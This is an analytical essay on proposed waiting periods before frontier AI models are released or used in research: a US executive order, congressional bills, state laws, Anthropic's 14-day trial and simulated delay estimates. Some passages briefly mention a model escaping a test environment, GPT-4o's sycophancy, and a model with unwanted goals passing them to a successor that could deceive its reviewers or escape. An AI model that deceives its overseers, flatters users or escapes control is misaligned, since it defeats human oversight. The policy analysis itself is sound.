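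A developer who takes part gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The partners, which might include utilities looking for flaws in their own software, also wait. The order sets no length for the partner stage, but if the government used all 30 days and the partners then had the model to themselves for another 30, the public would get it on day 60. A developer could also give the government three days or none.

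The order doesn't specify what agencies must do with their access, require them to report what they find, or cover a model that the developer retrains afterwards. Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework, which may settle these points. *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News) reported in August that the framework was ready. But *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it, and CBS News reported in September that it was still secret.

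An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Trump abandoned that version in May, and also mentions an early draft that would have made the review compulsory. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) links the withdrawal to fears that the order would hurt American competitiveness. The 30-day period therefore looks like a political compromise rather than an estimate of how long the tests take.

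Companies may feel they have little choice but to take part. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that companies that stay out risk national-security scrutiny and harm to their reputation. Skadden adds that they could be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts.

This informal pressure gives officials a good deal of discretion. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic was already suing over a Defense Department decision to label it a supply-chain risk. In August, five Democratic senators complained that federal oversight of new models was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration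 On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

### Bills in Congress

Several proposals would make government access compulsory but still let companies release their models regardless of what testers find. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes one of them, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act. Developers would have to give the government access to covered models, but they would not need its approval to release them or have to fix the problems it found. The NSA's director would share guidance, which companies could ignore.

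Opponents blocked a Senate bill with a 45-day access period in September 2026. A longer access period would allow slower tests, but it guarantees a delay only if the company must also hold the release until the period ends.

OpenAI has proposed a mandatory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that CAISI could not block a release and that a developer could launch if the evaluation ran past a deadline. The rule's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. For example, CAISI might have only one team, which needs 20 working days for each model, and a deadline of 30 working days. If three companies submitted models on the same day, the team would finish one evaluation in time, and the other two companies could launch without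 a result.

Other senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, are working on a draft that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. The company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text or agreed how far the power would extend.

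The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. It sets no waiting period for ordinary releases. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, developers must publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks "before or when" they deploy it, so a company could launch a model immediately after publishing its report.

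The bill helps reviewers more by giving them continuous access. Each of the largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside body, called an independent verification organisation, that could see unredacted records at any time. Its staff could follow a model through development, so they wouldn't have to start from nothing as a launch approached. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce.

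The Secretary could then impose a conditional hold, suspending the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, for a combined maximum of 135 days unless the Secretary renewed the final order, which would require a fresh finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. The Secretary would also have to justify the order at a hearing, so officials might err towards approval, as patent examiners do.

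The emergency power would apply only to very serious dangers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, observes that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. A model's escape from a test environment would probably be reportable even if it harmed nobody, but it would not by itself justify an order. A fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy would fall much further below the threshold.

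A changed model would need a new report only after a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a significant change in how the company deploys the model, such as a new feature, that calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. Regulators would have 180 days to write detailed criteria. Because the definition concerns deployment, whether it would cover an update that only retrained the model to be more agreeable is unclear.

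The bill has not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

### State and European requirements

The FRONTIER Act would override frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's law, SB 53, requires the largest companies to disclose their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to Scott Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*.

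SB 53 also requires a report on catastrophic risks before a public release, as does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* describes both requirements but mentions no minimum number of days between report and launch. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the federal draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. That draft let a company publish its report at the same time as it released the model.

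Around the time GPT-6 Astra launched, the lawmakers behind the three state laws asked AI companies to agree on a slower, independently verified pace of development (*Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Scott Wiener's office). Their appeal suggests that they did not expect their own laws to slow companies much.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. AI Futures Notes lists the conditions for selling such a model in the EU, including notification, evaluations, risk reduction and some cybersecurity. Meeting them can take time, but a well-prepared company might do most of the work before the model is ready and delay the release by a few days at most.

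### Amodei's wait before research use

Amodei's proposal of 30 November 2026 concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build the next generation of models. It would bar companies from using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models for its first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially.

He aims to draw a line between letting AI models write code for filtering data, which companies have done for years, and letting a model build its successor without any human understanding the process. The wait would let companies keep using AI in research but would temporarily exclude the newest models.

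Anthropic is trying a shorter delay, which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes as an experimental 14-day period after the company trains each model that advances the frontier. The commitment, quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, only bars using the new model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Safety research, other internal work and a public launch can go ahead. If Anthropic released a model on day 10, customers would have it for four days before the company's own capabilities researchers could use it.

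The trial therefore doesn't guarantee release reviewers any extra time. It could still help them, because safety staff can study the model before it influences its successor. But the commitment doesn't assign anyone to study it or specify any tests. Anthropic's earlier 24-hour review was much shorter, but it had assigned staff and specified tests.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a nine-month wait, which would go much further. Auditors would examine what a model had been doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Ideally the rule would exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but the group would drop the exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse.

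Anthropic's trial faces the same serious difficulty. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capabilities. For example, a researcher might use the new model to find out why another model makes mistakes on long tasks. The answer could help testers spot dangerous behaviour, but also help engineers train a more capable model.

### How much time a research wait might gain

The AI Futures Project used a simulation of AI progress to estimate the effect of both periods. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the results as delays to two milestones: a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which could fully automate AI research, and a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which could do nearly all white-collar work.

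| Wait before research use | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The delay is longer for the later milestone, presumably because more generations of models pass through the wait before it arrives.

These are median estimates from wide ranges of possible outcomes, and Lifland stresses that the figures for the longer wait are highly uncertain. The simulation of that wait also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental model improvement, and he calls both assumptions generous. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would probably gain less time. The 14-day estimate assumes that the trial continues throughout the period of rapid progress.

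Häggström reaches a larger figure for the total delay from a 14-day wait. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where humans lose control, so the waits add up to 84 days. He intends this as a generous estimate, because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait.

Research would continue with the previous model during each wait. Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers make three quarters as much progress with the old model as with the new one. Each 14-day wait then delays progress by 3.5 days, and six waits delay it by 21 days. That total happens to fall between Lifland's two estimates for the 14-day wait, though his simulation is far more elaborate.

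Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland's simulation suggests that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that is a slight underestimate. The same reasoning helps explain why the effect is so small. Six weeks is longer than 14 days, but the delay affects one training run while other research continues, whereas the 14-day wait would apply to one model after another.

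The simulation estimates the pace of progress, not how many flaws reviewers find. A 14-day wait before public launch could improve a review without changing either milestone.

### When the public waits and the company doesn't

AI Futures Notes argues that delaying only the public release could make AI more dangerous. Suppose a company uses a new model internally to build a more capable successor while the public waits. If the first model has unwanted goals, or serves the interests of a small group, it may pass them on to the successor before outsiders have studied either one. Reviewing the successor before release would then come too late, because it might already be able to deceive its reviewers or escape.

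Delaying public release also means fewer people have access to the strongest systems. Outside researchers can't study them, and society has less warning of what they can do. AI Futures Notes argues that giving access only to a few selected partners loses most of the benefits of a public release. It tentatively recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

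The post, which describes itself as less polished than usual, also gives arguments for delay. A delay probably reduces the near-term risk that criminals or terrorists will misuse a model. A public release also helps rivals, who can use the new model in their own research or train on its answers. Delaying public release might also be a first step towards restricting internal use.

This objection matters more the longer the delay. In the earlier calendar, a 14-day wait added only 12 days, compared with the 105 days between Mythos Preview's first internal use and the release of a similar model. A few extra days are unlikely to change who controls AI, but a wait of several months before public release might matter if models were improving one another quickly.

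The natural reply is to apply the wait to internal use as well, as annawang proposes. A wait before research use can reverse the gap. The AI Futures Project expects that, under the nine-month rule, companies would probably release models to the public before using them for AI research.

### Rivals, defenders and customers

A company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström complains that Anthropic won't adopt the 60-to-90-day wait unless competitors do the same.

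A compulsory rule largely removes this problem among the companies it covers. Suppose two companies file their reports on 1 March and 8 March and, without the rule, would launch four days later, on 5 March and 12 March. With a 14-day wait from filing, they launch on 15 March and 22 March, so the first company keeps its seven-day lead. A company outside the rule, perhaps in China, would gain ten days on both.

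The AI Futures Project replies that American limits would slow Chinese companies too. Those companies learn partly by training on the answers of American models and could also steal American methods, so slower American progress would leave them less to copy. TheZvi thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland agrees that limits are worthwhile, but he doubts the lead is long enough for the years of slowdown he considers necessary, so he wants an agreement with China. On any of these views, a ten-day delay would use up little of the lead, but a 90-day delay for every model could use up much of it if the lead is only a few months.

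Defenders may lose more from a waiting period than competitors gain. A model that finds software flaws can help an attacker break into a hospital, but it can also help the hospital's engineers fix them first. AI Futures Notes suggests that the balance between helping attackers and helping defenders depends on the type of attack. Biological attacks may be harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without taking much away from defenders, whereas refusing hacking requests takes away the skill that defenders need.

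Defenders could get the model during the waiting period, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. The executive order's sequence is partly wrong because the government's access window comes before the release to trusted partners. Letting defenders start on day 1, alongside the government's testers, would shorten their wait by up to 30 days, but it would also give more people access to a less thoroughly tested model.

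Ordinary customers have no such early access and would have to wait, even for repairs to the model they already use. A waiting period therefore needs an exception for urgent repairs. The exception should cover only the repair, or a company could release new abilities along with the repair and avoid the wait.

### Starting the clock on an early version

A company can finish its waiting period sooner by filing before the model is ready. Suppose it files version A on day 0, keeps training until day 12 and launches version B on day 14. It has waited 14 days, but reviewers have had two days with the version that customers will use.

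Restarting the waiting period after every change would prevent this, but it would also discourage late repairs. One compromise would be a shorter second wait for repairs, for example three days, during which testers rerun the tests whose results the repair could affect. Any change that raised the model's abilities would restart the full period. No known rule works this way.

Amodei's proposal has a different weakness, because its waiting period applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities and a company could avoid it by releasing a series of small updates. Ten updates that each improve a model by 3% on some overall measure would improve it by about 34% in total, though no single update would look significant. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that went through a full wait, not with the version just before it.

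The FRONTIER Act applies a similar principle when it defines a frontier model. It adds the computing power used in later fine-tuning to that of the original training run, so a developer can't avoid coverage by dividing training into stages. But this total determines only whether the bill covers a model, not whether an update needs another review.

Someone also has to decide when training has finished. Anthropic's 14 days start after training, but companies often continue to adjust a model after the main run. If the 14 days started after the main run and the adjustments took two weeks, the trial would delay almost nothing, because the wait would end just as the model became useful to researchers.

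### Checking that a company waited

A wait before public release is fairly easy to check, because the launch date is public and the regulator can issue a dated receipt when the company files its report. The fingerprint in annawang's proposal would let an auditor confirm that the model on sale matches the one in the report.

A wait before research use is much harder to verify than a wait before release. Outsiders can't see when Anthropic finished training a model or what its employees asked the model to do during the wait. The auditors in the AI Futures Project's plan would need access to records of how the company used the model, and they would still have to judge work that mixes safety with capabilities. Whistleblowers could help, but only if they knew exactly what the rule prohibited.

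TheZvi thinks any developer could game a mandatory risk report, and he notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy. He still supports independently audited reports, partly because past reports revealed facts embarrassing to the companies.

Because the standards under the White House framework are secret, a company could truthfully say that it gave the government 30 days of access, and nobody outside would know whether officials ran one test or a hundred. Officials may have good reasons to keep details of hacking tests classified, but they could still publish the dates of access, the number of staff who worked on the model, the general kinds of tests they ran and whether the company changed anything as a result.

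The AI Futures Project points out that a government can use subjective safety judgements to punish a company it dislikes, and that this is harder with a numerical limit that applies to every company. A fixed 14-day wait for all frontier models would leave officials less room for favouritism than discretionary powers would, but it would delay a safe model for as long as a dangerous one. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models through a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports that power but doubts that officials can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

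### Whether the periods are too short

Häggström considers 14 days almost worthless. He wants companies to stop building systems that they believe could kill everyone, and he estimates that the trial would gain less than three months even under generous assumptions. Lifland is more positive, calling 14 days "non-negligible". He thinks the trial would give Anthropic useful practice, though he wants a period much longer than 60 to 90 days.

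They both judge the wait by how much it slows AI progress. The right length for reviewing a release depends on the work the review involves, and even 90 days would be too short for an assessment as long as Apollo Research's unless the testers started before the wait began. A single legal waiting period for both purposes would probably be too short to slow research much and longer than many reviews need.

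The practice Lifland hopes for will help others only if Anthropic records what happens. It could note how often capabilities researchers asked to use a model early, how staff classified borderline work, and which problems testers found during the 14 days. Comparing those problems with the ones that appeared in the following month would give some idea of whether a longer wait would have caught more.
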